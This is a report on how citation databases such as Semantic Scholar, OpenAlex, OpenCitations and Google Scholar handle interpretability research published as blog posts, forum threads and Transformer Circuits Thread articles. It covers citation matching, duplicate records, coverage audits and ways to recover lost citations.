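# Interpretability research in blog posts and forum writeups: what citation databases miss and how it can be recovered

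## Where interpretability research is published and what a citation database records

Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network respond to and how they combine to turn an input into an output. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover the computations a network performs, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, makes this comparison and describes an early attempt on very small language models.

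Interpretability researchers publish much of their work as web articles, forum posts and company blog posts, outside journals, conferences and preprint servers such as arXiv, where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review. In this report, "informal publication" refers to all such work. It reaches readers quickly and is free to read, but it fits badly into citation databases such as Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, which store entries for scholarly works and the references between them. People use these databases to count how often others cite a work and to find out where a result came from.

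A food scientist, for example, might publish a journal article on why sourdough rises faster in some homes than in others, and cite an earlier journal article on wild yeasts and a blog post in which a baker first described the effect. A citation database holds a record for the new article, with its title, authors and identifier. Each of the two items in the article's reference list is a reference string, which is only text until the database's software identifies the work it refers to. This step is called citation matching. The database then stores a citation link, which connects the new article's record to the cited work's record. Matching is easiest when the reference string includes a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent number that a publisher registers for a document and that stays the same when the web address changes.

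The yeast article has a DOI, so the citation database links to it. The baker's post has only a web address and may well have no record at all. A historian of baking who wants to know who noticed the effect first might use lineage tracing, which means following citation links backwards from the newest article. That search will find the yeast article but miss the baker's post.

### The outlets

Interpretability has many such bakers, and they publish in several kinds of place.

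| Outlet | Who publishes there | Review | DOI | arXiv copies | Reference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill (on hiatus since 2021) | Machine learning researchers from any institution | Editors and outside reviewers, before publication | Yes | Unusual | Structured entries behind the page |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | Anthropic's interpretability team | Colleagues; sometimes invited outside commentary | No | Some of the main articles | Structured entries, separate from the text |
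| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Anyone with an account on LessWrong; approved members on the Alignment Forum | Votes and comments, after publication | No | Up to the author | Often just links in the running text |
| Company research blogs | Staff and research fellows | Internal, and rarely described | Usually not | Varies | Usually a reference section with links |
| Personal sites | Anyone | Whatever the author arranges | Usually not | Varies | No standard form |

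Distill was a journal, but it is easy to misclassify as a blog because it had wide pages and interactive figures. Its editors sent submissions out to reviewers, and its articles got DOIs. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, has the DOI 10.23915/distill.00007. From March 2020 to April 2021, Distill ran the Circuits thread, a series in which Olah, Nick Cammarata and others analyzed an image-recognition network neuron by neuron. The volunteer editors put the journal on hiatus in 2021 because they were worn out and had come to doubt that authors needed a journal when they could publish on their own sites.

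The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published on its website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, since December 2021. The site takes its name from the Distill series. Its feed, as relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, had 55 entries by 6 July 2026. Nineteen of them are "Circuits Updates", roughly monthly collections of small results. Some of these are more important than the title suggests. In the July 2025 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah revisited the 2021 *Mathematical Framework* article, which he co-wrote, in light of methods the team did not have at the time. Someone who finds the 2021 article through a database could easily miss this later discussion.

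The Transformer Circuits Thread issues no DOIs. Elhage and colleagues supply a citation for their article in BibTeX, the usual file format for references, which lists the Thread as the journal and puts the web address in a free-text note. The article's references are also stored in structured form, but the browser adds the citation marks only when it renders the page. Software that extracts the text without rendering the page gets a sentence about GPT-3, LaMDA and Codex with a stray space after each name where the citation should be.

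Review on the Thread has mostly meant feedback from colleagues, but Anthropic also sought outside commentary on its largest article of 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published on 6 July with sixteen authors, reports that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The idea comes from a theory of human consciousness, so Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind that theory, as well as several specialists in AI consciousness and the head of interpretability at a rival laboratory. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this process resembled ordinary peer review. Dehaene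 and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with the team in May and June, while the article was still changing, partly in response. They thought the model's apparent capacity of about 25 concepts at once was high compared with the three or four items that human working memory holds. Further analysis then suggested that the 25 concepts overlapped and amounted to about six coherent ideas. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

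That is more scrutiny than many conference papers get, and the reviewers signed their reviews. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and no editor had to approve the article before publication. There is also no reason to think the Thread's smaller items get similar scrutiny.

Readers review posts publicly, after publication, on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and the Alignment Forum, its smaller sister site for research on AI alignment. This review can be substantial, or there may be none. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Nanda and seven co-authors explained why Google DeepMind's team had turned away from full reverse engineering, has 151 points on LessWrong and 62 on the Alignment Forum, with 41 comments. LessWrong also holds a yearly vote on older posts, and a prediction market gave this one a 45% chance of finishing in the top fifty for 2025. By contrast, *LLMs are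 not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which reported measurements on 23 language models, has one point and no comments.

Forum pages carry hidden tags that give the title and author in machine-readable form, which helps a database create a record if it reads them. References can be harder for software to find. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to two works by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and cites them in its opening sentence by linking the word "two" to one and the word "posts" to the other. Readers can click through to both works, but a program that searches for reference strings would miss the citations.

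Company blogs tend to look more like papers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) comes with a PDF, a plain-text version and a BibTeX entry with a web address but no DOI. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* has numbered references with full author lists and links, and it starts from two Thread articles published in March 2025. But when one informal publication cites another, the database may have no record of either, which leaves nothing to attach a citation link to, however good the reference list is.

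Personal sites follow no common pattern, and the same work may have two addresses. The post by inneratom-ai is a link post, a forum entry that points to a version on the author's own site. People also make link posts for other people's work. GreaterWrong's *transformer circuits*, a list of forum posts on the subject, includes a link post from July 2022 that points to a Thread article and received its own comment.

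### Three cases that look alike

These pages fall into three groups for a citation database, though they all look like blogs to a reader. Most confusion about "blog posts missing from the databases" comes from treating the three groups as one.

An indexed web journal such as Distill supplies the metadata citation databases need, so they can record its articles even though they resemble blog posts. A citing author can still leave the DOI out of a reference, but that is true of any journal.

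A post with a formal copy is available both on the web and in a source that databases index, such as arXiv, which registers a DOI for each paper. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (August 2026) analyzes the J-lens, the tool built for the global-workspace article to find its reportable representations. It cites that article by arXiv number and DOI, so a formal copy existed within weeks of the July release. It cites *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, a Thread article from March 2022, the same way. Both entries identify the articles but not the Thread, where they were first published.

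The third group has no formal copy. A well-known example from the same reference list is a 2020 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. It describes the logit lens, a technique for reading off a language model's provisional guess at each layer and an ancestor of tools like the J-lens. The entry in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives the author's pseudonym, the title, the word "LessWrong", the year and a web address, but no identifying number that a database could look up.

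A work can change groups over time. The induction heads article was posted to arXiv in September 2022, six months after publication. The gap may have been much longer for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the May 2024 Thread article behind Anthropic's demonstration of a Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. A podcast episode, *Finding Millions of Readable Concepts Inside a Real, Deployed AI Model* (2026), says that research was posted to arXiv on 28 May 2026, though a podcast is weak evidence for a date. If that date is right, one of the field's best-known results had no formal copy for two years, and papers written in that time could cite only its web address.

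### An argument conducted on web pages

The field's early practice of publishing informally continues, and one of its liveliest disputes in the autumn of 2026 took place almost entirely in informal publications.

Researchers disagree about whether a single neuron in a network means anything on its own. The Thread article *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and that researchers should train a second model to extract better units. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, estimates that in one open language model roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, taken separately) have one main function. The essay is a 65-minute read on its own website under Goodfire's domain. Some early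 reviewers read it, and its subtitle describes it as informal and a working hypothesis.

Goodfire published the technical companion by Tigges and colleagues on 10 November, and the forum reply by testingthewaters appeared four days later. On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Five days later, inneratom-ai ran the companion paper's test of how few neurons a model needs on models of different sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word fragment rises about twentyfold.

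Any grouping of work this recent into the three categories is provisional, since a formal copy can follow months later. Goodfire's suggested citation for the companion paper gives only the web address, and both forum replies direct readers to the company's web pages. Arora, Wu and colleagues addressed the same question in a conventional paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which they presented at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features that most of the field had adopted instead. A database user is likely to find that paper first and could mistake it for the whole discussion.

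The older works in the dispute come from the same kinds of outlet. Of the four works Shone and Dunlap cite for the observation that neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, one appeared in Distill and two on the Thread. The Distill article, *Zoom In*, presented a circuit in which a network seemed to spread its representation of cars across unrelated dog neurons. That circuit became the standard illustration of why neurons are hard to read. Cammarata, an author of *Zoom In*, found the circuit with Olah in 2019, and the new essay says they misread it. A database that includes the journal article but not the essay therefore records the claim without an author's correction, which is much worse than an inaccurate citation count.

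### Why researchers publish this way

On the Thread's home page, Anthropic says that interpretability research benefits from interactive articles and that the team would previously have submitted its work to Distill. Because Distill was on hiatus, the team instead followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had built standalone websites for projects such as *World Models*. Readers seem to like the result. Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a blog of annotated links, was delighted that the Thread's two big articles of March 2025 were published as web pages with interactive diagrams and linkable sections rather than as PDFs.

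Some findings also go unpublished in journals and conferences because they are too small to fill a paper. In the introduction to the July 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic explains that it included certain items because the team is unlikely ever to write them up, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Negative results are also hard to place in a conference. Google DeepMind's team runs a series of progress updates on LessWrong, and one post reports that sparse autoencoders, the most popular kind of "second model" for extracting features, performed disappointingly on practical tasks, which is useful for researchers to know before they commit to a long project on them.

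Blog posts and forums also allow fast, open argument, though nobody has to answer a criticism or even read it. The neuron dispute went from a companion paper to independent measurements on 23 models in eighteen days, less time than a conference takes to collect reviews.

These are good reasons to publish on the web, but publishing there doesn't require giving up a DOI. Distill had both interactive figures and DOIs, and the global-workspace article has both a web version and an arXiv copy. Going by Anthropic's account of where it would have sent its work, the Thread's early articles might well have had DOIs too if Distill had stayed open.

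## How a reference becomes a counted citation, and where a blog post drops out

Databases differ in how they turn a reference string into a citation link, so a reference without a DOI never becomes a link in some of them, while in others the DOI hardly matters. The organizations that run the databases document this process fairly well, but with journal articles and preprints in mind, so working out what happens to a web article takes some inference.

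*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the 2021 Thread article by Elhage and colleagues, is a good test case because its page shows no DOI. The page offers a short citation, which gives Elhage "et al.", the title, the Thread and the year, and a BibTeX entry, which lists all 25 authors. Even authors who follow these instructions exactly will therefore produce two different reference strings for the same article, depending on which they copy.

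### One reference string in Semantic Scholar

Semantic Scholar is a free search service that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched in 2015. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney et al., 2023) describes how the institute builds it and reports that it held about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links in January 2023. Suppose a new paper on arXiv lists Elhage et al. (2021) in its bibliography.

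Semantic Scholar needs records before it can link anything. It takes in data from more than 50 sources, most of them daily, including Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, arXiv, publishers that have agreements with Ai2, and Ai2's own crawler, a program that collects documents from the web. The new paper arrives from arXiv with its PDF, but the article it cites may not have a record. Crossref has no entry for a Thread article without a DOI, so unless somebody has also put the article on arXiv, the crawler is the most likely source of a record. Kinney and colleagues do not say which sites the crawler visits, or whether it keeps web pages that have no PDF.

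Next, the software has to read the new paper's bibliography. Sources usually supply only a title, author names, a venue and a date, so the software has to extract the references from the PDF. A PDF is a set of instructions for where to print characters on a page, so one program has to infer the words and their order. Another uses an image of each page to locate the paragraphs, tables and figures. A third labels each stretch of text as a title, an author name, a bibliography entry and so on, and further software splits each bibliography entry into its parts. Kinney and colleagues acknowledge that this process makes errors. An error seems likely when, for example, a list of 25 authors runs over a page break.

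Semantic Scholar then compares the entry's title and authors with those of the papers it holds, using fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in wording. Kinney and colleagues don't mention DOIs in their account of this step. Matching on title and authors helps web articles, because a reference with neither a DOI nor a web address can still be matched if Semantic Scholar has a record of the article. For Elhage et al., the match presumably depends mostly on the title, because one reference may list a single author and another all 25.

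If the match is good enough, Semantic Scholar stores a citation link from the new paper to the article, and the article's citation count goes up by one. Semantic Scholar also keeps the sentence that contains the citation, and a trained model labels the citation as background information, use of a method or comparison of results.

In Semantic Scholar, a missing DOI probably matters most at intake, possibly years before the citation is made. This account dates from 2023, and Ai2 expected to eventually use a trained model in the matching step, so some details may have changed.

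### Five ways to lose a citation

A citation of a web article can go wrong at several points, some of which the documentation covers much better than others.

| What goes wrong | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The cited article has no record | Its citations have nothing to attach to | Inference from Semantic Scholar's sources |
| The article has a cited-only record | It can collect citations, but the trail ends there | Google's documentation for Google Scholar; inference for Semantic Scholar |
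| Variant titles produce several records | Each record gets part of the count | Kinney and colleagues describe the problem but give no error rate |
| A database handles the web version and the formal copy badly | Two records divide the count; one shared record may have the wrong date | Documentation of the general rules; inference for Thread articles |
| A web article has no PDF | Its own references never become links | Inference from Semantic Scholar's use of PDFs |

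A cited-only record exists because other works cite the article, and it has no reference list of its own. Kinney and colleagues do not explain whether Semantic Scholar discards a bibliography entry that matches no existing record or makes a new record from it. A blog post that the crawler has missed can have a citation count only if Semantic Scholar makes a new record.

Semantic Scholar often receives the same paper from several sources. Titles alone don't reliably identify these duplicates, because authors sometimes retitle a paper between versions and different papers can have similar titles. The software therefore groups papers with similar titles, and a trained model scores each pair within a group on the similarity of their titles, abstracts, authors and venues. Ai2 trained this model on papers that came with a PDF or a DOI. It treated pairs with the same DOI or PDF as duplicates, and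 pairs with similar titles but different DOIs or PDFs as distinct papers. A Thread page has neither a PDF nor a DOI, so the training data probably included few pairs like a Thread article and its arXiv copy, and it is hard to predict how the model would score them.

A matching rule loose enough to join two versions of one article might also join two instalments of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that report unrelated results. The instalments share a name and a venue, and their titles differ mainly in the month.

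These decisions can change. Researchers can claim their author page and correct the list of papers on it, and Ai2 staff make corrections when people email them. Each monthly data release includes a table for tracking how records have merged since the last one. An article's citation count could therefore change between releases even if nobody has cited it in the meantime.

Even a correct merger can give a work the wrong date. If the merged record for the induction heads article took the date of its arXiv copy, a paper that cited the article in the six months before that copy appeared would seem older than the article itself. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* the gap may be two years, which would make it much harder to work out who influenced whom.

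The lack of a PDF does more harm to lineage tracing than to the article's own citation count. Going by Kinney and colleagues' description, Semantic Scholar gets its reference lists from PDFs, so it could count citations to an article that exists only as a web page but miss the article's own references. Someone tracing a 2026 paper's citations backwards could reach Elhage et al. and get no further, although the page discusses plenty of earlier research on language models. The page also cites later research in a summary of follow-up work added in February 2023, which a database could miss even if it had extracted every reference from the page on the day of publication.

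A web page can list its references in a form that software can read without a PDF. RStudio, a software company, documents a tool for writing Distill-style web articles that puts the details of each cited work in a hidden tag on the page. These tags help only if the database reads them, and Kinney and colleagues don't mention Semantic Scholar doing so.

### Looking up an article by its web address

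The web address is often the only exact piece of information in a reference to a blog post, and Semantic Scholar can do very little with it. According to Ai2's documentation, its tools for letting AI models and other programs query the database can look up a paper by Semantic Scholar's own number, DOI, arXiv number or a few other identifiers. They also accept web addresses, but only from five sites: semanticscholar.org, arxiv.org, aclweb.org, acm.org and biorxiv.org. Apart from Semantic Scholar's own site, these belong to two preprint servers and two learned societies in computing.

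Papers from sites not listed here can also have records in Semantic Scholar, and the same tools can find them by title. The database takes papers from more than 50 sources and held nearly 32 million in medicine alone in 2023.

The limit matters to anyone who wants to turn links collected from posts into citations. A program can use an arXiv address to find a record directly. For an address on LessWrong or the Thread, it has to find the title first and then run a text search, which may return the wrong work even though the address is exact.

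### Databases that start from identifiers

OpenCitations, a nonprofit that publishes citation data for anyone to reuse, took a much stricter approach from the start. In *COCI, the OpenCitations Index of Crossref open DOI-to-DOI citations*, Heibi, Peroni and Shotton (2019) explain how they built the organization's first index, released in 2018. Their program searched the reference lists in Crossref for references that included a DOI, and stored a link from the citing DOI to each cited DOI. This produced more than 445 million links without relying on uncertain title matches. They acknowledged that many references in Crossref point to works without DOIs, and the program skipped all of these.

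The reference string for Elhage et al. has no DOI, so the program creates no link, even if the citing author typed the title carefully and OpenCitations has a record for the article from another source.

The current version draws on more sources but keeps most of the rule. *The OpenCitations Index* (Heibi, Moretti and colleagues, 2024) reports about 2.01 billion links from five sources by July 2024. Links from Crossref, the Japan Link Center and DataCite, a DOI agency originally set up for research data, are included only if the source explicitly gives a DOI for the cited work. Links from the US National Institutes of Health need PubMed numbers, the identifiers of a biomedical index, for both the citing and the cited work. Only links from OpenAIRE, a European research infrastructure, can use arXiv numbers, and OpenAIRE supplies less than 1% of the total, compared with about 80% from Crossref.

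The OpenCitations software can handle web addresses as identifiers, so the limit is not technical. But Heibi and colleagues list the kinds of link they accept from each source, and none has a web address at either end.

A formal copy only partly solves this. If a journal article cites the induction heads article by arXiv number alone, Crossref's record of the reference may still lack a DOI, and then OpenCitations gets no link from it. References written before the copy existed are even less likely to produce a link, because there was no DOI to cite. Semantic Scholar could in principle attach those older references to the arXiv record, because the title is the same.

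OpenCitations also uses identifiers to recognize duplicates, checking whether it already holds a work by searching for the identifiers that the source supplies. Two versions with different DOIs would presumably remain separate records unless some source listed both DOIs together. This strictness should keep false matches rare, so OpenCitations is a good source for confirming that a citation exists but a poor one for ruling one out.

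OpenAlex began closer to this model but has moved away from it. The nonprofit OurResearch launched it in January 2022 to replace Microsoft Academic Graph, a large free database that Microsoft was closing. In *OpenAlex*, Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022) describe a catalogue of about 209 million works that collected new ones from Crossref, PubMed and repositories such as arXiv. The DOI was the preferred identifier, but only about half the works had one, so a work could enter without a DOI if one of these sources held it.

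OpenAlex also matches preprints with their published articles by computing a kind of fingerprint for each version. It reports both versions and treats the publisher's as the main one. Priem and colleagues had journals and preprint servers in mind, so it is not obvious how the software would handle a Thread article, where the web page came first and the arXiv copy is the more conventional document.

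In its review of 2024, OpenAlex reported that it had started that year to extract references from the full text of PDFs and to match references that lack DOIs. The second change matters more for blog posts. It implies that OpenAlex's own matching had previously missed references like Elhage et al., though some older links may have come from Microsoft's database. OpenAlex citation counts from 2023 and 2026 may therefore differ as much because of the change in method as because of new citations.

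OpenAlex launched a complete rebuild of its database, called Walden, in November 2025. Priem (2025), in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*, announced better reference parsing and 190 million new works from DataCite and institutional repositories. According to OpenAlex's launch post, the new works include datasets and software as well as papers. The total came to more than 464 million works, but users have to choose to include the additional ones, and Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, cautions that these have poorer metadata. By January 2026, OpenAlex (2026) gave the total as 477 million.

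This huge increase probably helps informal publications less than the numbers suggest. The new works come from DataCite and from repositories, so a post benefits if somebody has deposited it in a repository. A post that exists only on LessWrong or a company blog has gained no obvious way into OpenAlex. Better reference parsing could help indirectly by reading more of the reference strings that mention such posts, but a string still needs a record to match. Göttingen State and University Library's *Walden* compares OpenAlex before and after the rebuild but covers only journal articles from 2018 to 2024, so it can't show how much the rebuild helped informal publications.

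### Google Scholar and the open web

Of the four databases, Google Scholar looks the most promising for web articles. Google's software crawls the web for scholarly work and accepts ordinary web pages as well as PDFs. It also creates cited-only records, which it labels "citation". According to Google Scholar's *Search Help*, these records are for articles that other scholarly articles refer to but that Google hasn't found online. Users can hide them by unchecking a box.

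Google Scholar seems to need little information to create such an entry. In 2008 a Google employee explained that it does so basically whenever it learns that an item exists, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Scholar Citations Cannot Be Removed* (2008) reported. The remark is old but fits the current help page. A blog post could have many citations in Google Scholar even if Google has never recognized it as a scholarly article. The description "not found online" would not fit such a post, since anyone can open it in a browser.

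Full indexing is harder to get. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* ask for a site made up mainly of scholarly articles, with each article at its own address and at least the abstract visible straight away. Any hidden tags describing an article must give its title, at least the first author's full name and the year. If any of these is missing, Google's software ignores the tags and tries to work out the details from the layout, where it looks for the title in the largest text at the top.

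Most Thread articles look like reasonable candidates under these rules, but the *Circuits Updates* fit less well. Google says it can't effectively index several abstracts on one page. An instalment might therefore get a record, but a single result inside it probably won't, however often people cite that result.

Google also says that an article's references should be in a numbered list under a standard heading such as "References", each a formal citation without commentary. For Thread articles, the outcome depends on whether Google's software renders the page when it visits. Forum posts that cite only through links in the text, as testingthewaters does, don't meet the standard. That reply could get a record in Google Scholar and still add nothing to Goodfire's citation counts.

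Google Scholar's advice for individual researchers is much simpler. It tells them to put a PDF on a personal website and link to it from a list of publications. The PDF should have the title in large type, the authors' names below it and a reference section at the end. Google should normally find it within several weeks. Goodfire's companion paper by Tigges and colleagues comes with a PDF, so it already nearly follows this advice.

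Google Scholar also has the most generous policy on versions. Its *Publisher Support* explains that it groups the versions of a work and pools their citations because people often cite a preprint as well as the journal article. If the grouping works for a Thread article and its arXiv copy, citations of both should add up to one count. But the software can also group different works by mistake, because according to the guidelines it often treats documents with the same title as duplicates. This can happen when a site's name ends up in the title field of every page.

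Google Scholar's citation counts can fall. According to its help page, this may happen because the paper, or papers that cite it, disappeared from the web or changed format in a way that makes them hard for the software to process. Corrections to existing records usually take six to nine months, and sometimes more than a year. This matters for personal sites and company blogs, which can move or disappear with little notice.

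Limited access to Google Scholar's data is a more serious problem for researchers. Google provides no bulk data, asks people not to download results automatically, and shows at most 1,000 results for any search. Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenCitations all let users download their databases, so anyone studying the whole citation network of interpretability will probably use one of those three, even though Google Scholar may have more of the blog posts.

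Google Scholar includes some forum posts, but it is hard to tell how many. Readers have found posts from the Alignment Forum in its results. Readers also found posts from a related discussion forum listed under the wrong titles, and a search limited to that forum returned about 48 entries. It seems more likely that Google's software read those pages and picked the wrong text than that these were cited-only records, which normally take their titles from a reference list. The hidden tags on LessWrong and Alignment Forum pages should prevent some of these errors. Google could still leave out most forum posts under its own rules, because a forum doesn't consist primarily of scholarly articles.

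The figure of 48 deserves little weight because, according to Google Scholar's guidelines, a search limited to one site covers only the primary version of each paper, and Google estimates the number of results from a small part of its index. Google recommends measuring coverage by searching for the titles of several dozen papers from the site. Title searches are also worth running in the other databases before concluding that a particular post is absent, since an article with no DOI and no PDF may still have a record through some route that the documentation doesn't mention.

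## What audits of reference lists show

Documentation describes how databases should turn references into citation links. Several groups of researchers have checked what happens in practice by comparing papers' reference lists with the links that databases store.

Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026) give one of the clearest comparisons in the appendix of *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*. They reviewed 181 works on getting answers out of large collections of tables, and suspected that the research communities working on this problem rarely cite each other. To check which works cite which, they used GROBID, a program that reads bibliographies out of PDFs, to extract 8,473 references from 180 of the works. They then compared the titles in these references with the titles of the 181 works and found 959 citation links, 96% of them from exact matches.

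They then looked for links between the same works in two databases and found 809 in Semantic Scholar and 109 in OpenAlex. Together the databases added only 40 links that GROBID had missed, which brought the total to 999. Semantic Scholar had 81% of these known links and OpenAlex had 11%. These rates are approximate because the links were matched automatically. The true rates would be lower if all three methods missed some links, and higher if some matches were false.

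Most of the 181 works come from peer-reviewed conferences, journals and workshops, so these losses have little to do with blog posts. The audit covers another field, but it gives a baseline. If databases lose a similar share of the links between formal interpretability papers, the missing blog posts add to that loss.

Gomm and colleagues give no reason for OpenAlex's very low figure, which is far out of line with the results of much larger audits.

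### Audits of millions of papers

*Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAlex with the two main subscription databases, using about 16.8 million papers from 2015 to 2022 that all three held. For these papers, Web of Science recorded 725 million references, Scopus 727 million and OpenAlex 586 million.

OpenAlex seems to be missing about a fifth of the references because Web of Science and Scopus also keep references to works they don't index, and OpenAlex mostly doesn't. References to works that a database itself indexes are called source references. OpenAlex had 34.9 of these per paper, and the other two had 33.4 each. When Culbert and colleagues counted only references to works published since 1996, Scopus had the most, but the differences were small.

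The difference from the 11% probably comes from the choice of papers. Culbert and colleagues included only papers with a DOI that appeared in all three databases. Machine learning papers often lack a DOI, and reference lists in the field tend to cite papers from ICLR, a major conference, by their address on OpenReview, which hosts its submissions and reviews. Gomm and colleagues also included papers from as late as 2026, after OpenAlex had finished its rebuild, so the rebuild does not seem to have solved the problem. Interpretability researchers publish at many of the same conferences, so a study of their citations in OpenAlex would probably find something closer to Gomm and colleagues' result.

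Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex: Features, advantages and limitations*, found that 173.5 million OpenAlex records, 64% of the standard database, have no references. Some of these documents presumably cite nothing, but the most cited one, the manual for the statistical programming language R, has a reference section with nine entries. In another example, OpenAlex kept five of an article's nine references. One of the missing four was to a monograph that has its own OpenAlex record, so OpenAlex can miss a citation even when it has a record for the cited work.

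Combining databases can still leave most papers with no recorded references. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) added OpenAlex's citation links to the 2.54 billion in Semantic Scholar. This increased the number of links by 8.7%, but the share of papers with no recorded references fell only from 59.1% to 56.1%. The gaps are also uneven. *Beyond openness* (2025) reports that only 7% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex have any references recorded.

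The subscription databases also lose links. Rodrigues, Lopes and Batista (2025), in *Detecting incoherent citation data among three bibliometric platforms*, looked for cases in which a database held both the citing and the cited paper but no link between them. For each paper, they merged the lists of citing works from Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex. When Web of Science or Scopus lacked one of the citations, they checked whether that database had a record of the citing work.

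Across 1,989 papers from their university, Rodrigues and colleagues found that Web of Science was missing 1,075 citations, about 4.5% of those it should have had, and Scopus was missing 1,137, about 3.8%. In Web of Science, newer papers were missing a larger share of their citations, on average 13.2% for papers from 2021 compared with 5.3% for papers from 2015. Some of these gaps may close, but slowly. Rodrigues and colleagues cite another team's finding that the two databases corrected only about 13% of missing citations in 14 months.

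These rates cover only papers with DOIs. The university's system held about 52,000 papers, and Rodrigues and colleagues had to leave out nearly 40,000 that had no DOI on record. They also left out Google Scholar, partly because it doesn't supply DOIs. Their method excludes the kind of work most likely to lose citations. Other audits also start from conventional publications. Dunkel and Hausner describe a 2024 study in which Gusenbauer used 259 journal articles to compare the citation coverage of 59 databases.

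The evidence on Google Scholar is older. Culbert and colleagues cite two studies by Martín-Martín and colleagues, from 2018 and 2021, which compared roughly 2.5 million and 3.1 million citations. Google Scholar had the widest coverage in both, and in the 2018 study it included nearly all the citations found in Web of Science and Scopus. This fits Google Scholar's policy of crawling the open web, but neither study measured how well it covers blog posts.

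*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to estimate how many cited works AI models had invented. It searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found a match for 95.1% of the references. A match shows only that the cited work has a record in at least one of the databases. The citing paper's record may still have no link to it, so the 95.1% can't be compared directly with the earlier figures of 81% and 11%.

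Zhao and colleagues then used a language model to remove reference strings that were unlikely to be academic, which cut the unmatched share from 4.9% to 2.33%. Better title extraction reduced it to 1.54%. Removing non-academic references makes sense in a search for invented papers, but it probably also removes many blog posts. The first drop suggests that only roughly 2.6% of all references were both non-academic and unmatched, which is a useful comparison for interpretability.

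Software errors can also make a database look worse than it is. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a 2026 re-audit of AI survey papers, examined references that had failed automatic verification. About 78.5% were real papers whose details the software had garbled while reading the PDF, and 5.1% were entirely made up. Gomm and colleagues' comparison is less exposed to this problem because they searched for 181 titles they already knew.

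### Counting citations to works that a database does not index

Bibliometricians dealt with missing works long before researchers wrote blog posts. Computer scientists publish much of their research in conference proceedings, which the older journal-based databases covered poorly, and scholars in the humanities write books. A count limited to indexed works undervalues both groups. In 2006, Butler and Visser described a way around this by counting citations to works that the database does not index.

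The method works because databases such as Web of Science keep a reference string even when the cited work has no full record. An analyst draws up a list of books or proceedings papers, searches the stored strings for each one, including abbreviated and misspelled versions, and adds up the matches to get its citation count.

The same approach could work for blog posts. An analyst could search the stored strings for "Transformer Circuits Thread" and count the papers that cite each article. This wouldn't work in OpenAlex, which discards the strings it can't match. Culbert and colleagues see this as a serious limitation because researchers can't try their own matching methods on the discarded strings.

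Even where it works, the method recovers only citations from papers that the database indexes. It also doesn't recover the post's own references, so it can correct a citation count, but lineage tracing still stops at the post.

A related measure, internal coverage, is the share of references that point to works the database indexes. Even for the mainstream papers in Culbert and colleagues' sample, it was only about 77% for both Web of Science and Scopus. The rate varies greatly by field. Culbert and colleagues cite Moed's analysis of references from 2002, in which the predecessor of Web of Science covered about 90% of references in molecular biology and biochemistry but far fewer in the arts and humanities. There is no agreed minimum, but a low rate is a good reason to distrust a field's citation counts.

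For an individual researcher, the loss can be much greater. *Citation Autobiography* is a case study by a researcher who spent nearly fifteen years collecting citations to their own work. Excluding self-citations, the same predecessor database had captured 28.8% of all the citations and 42.2% of those in print. These percentages come from one person's record and may not apply to anyone else, but few audits involve such a long search by hand.

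### The share of informal references in interpretability papers

Nobody appears to have published the share of interpretability references that point to blogs or forums. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) come close in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field. They print citations of peer-reviewed papers and books in orange and all other citations in green, and warn readers not to assume that green means lower quality. The colours help readers judge evidence, but green covers both blog posts and arXiv preprints, and databases handle preprints much better.

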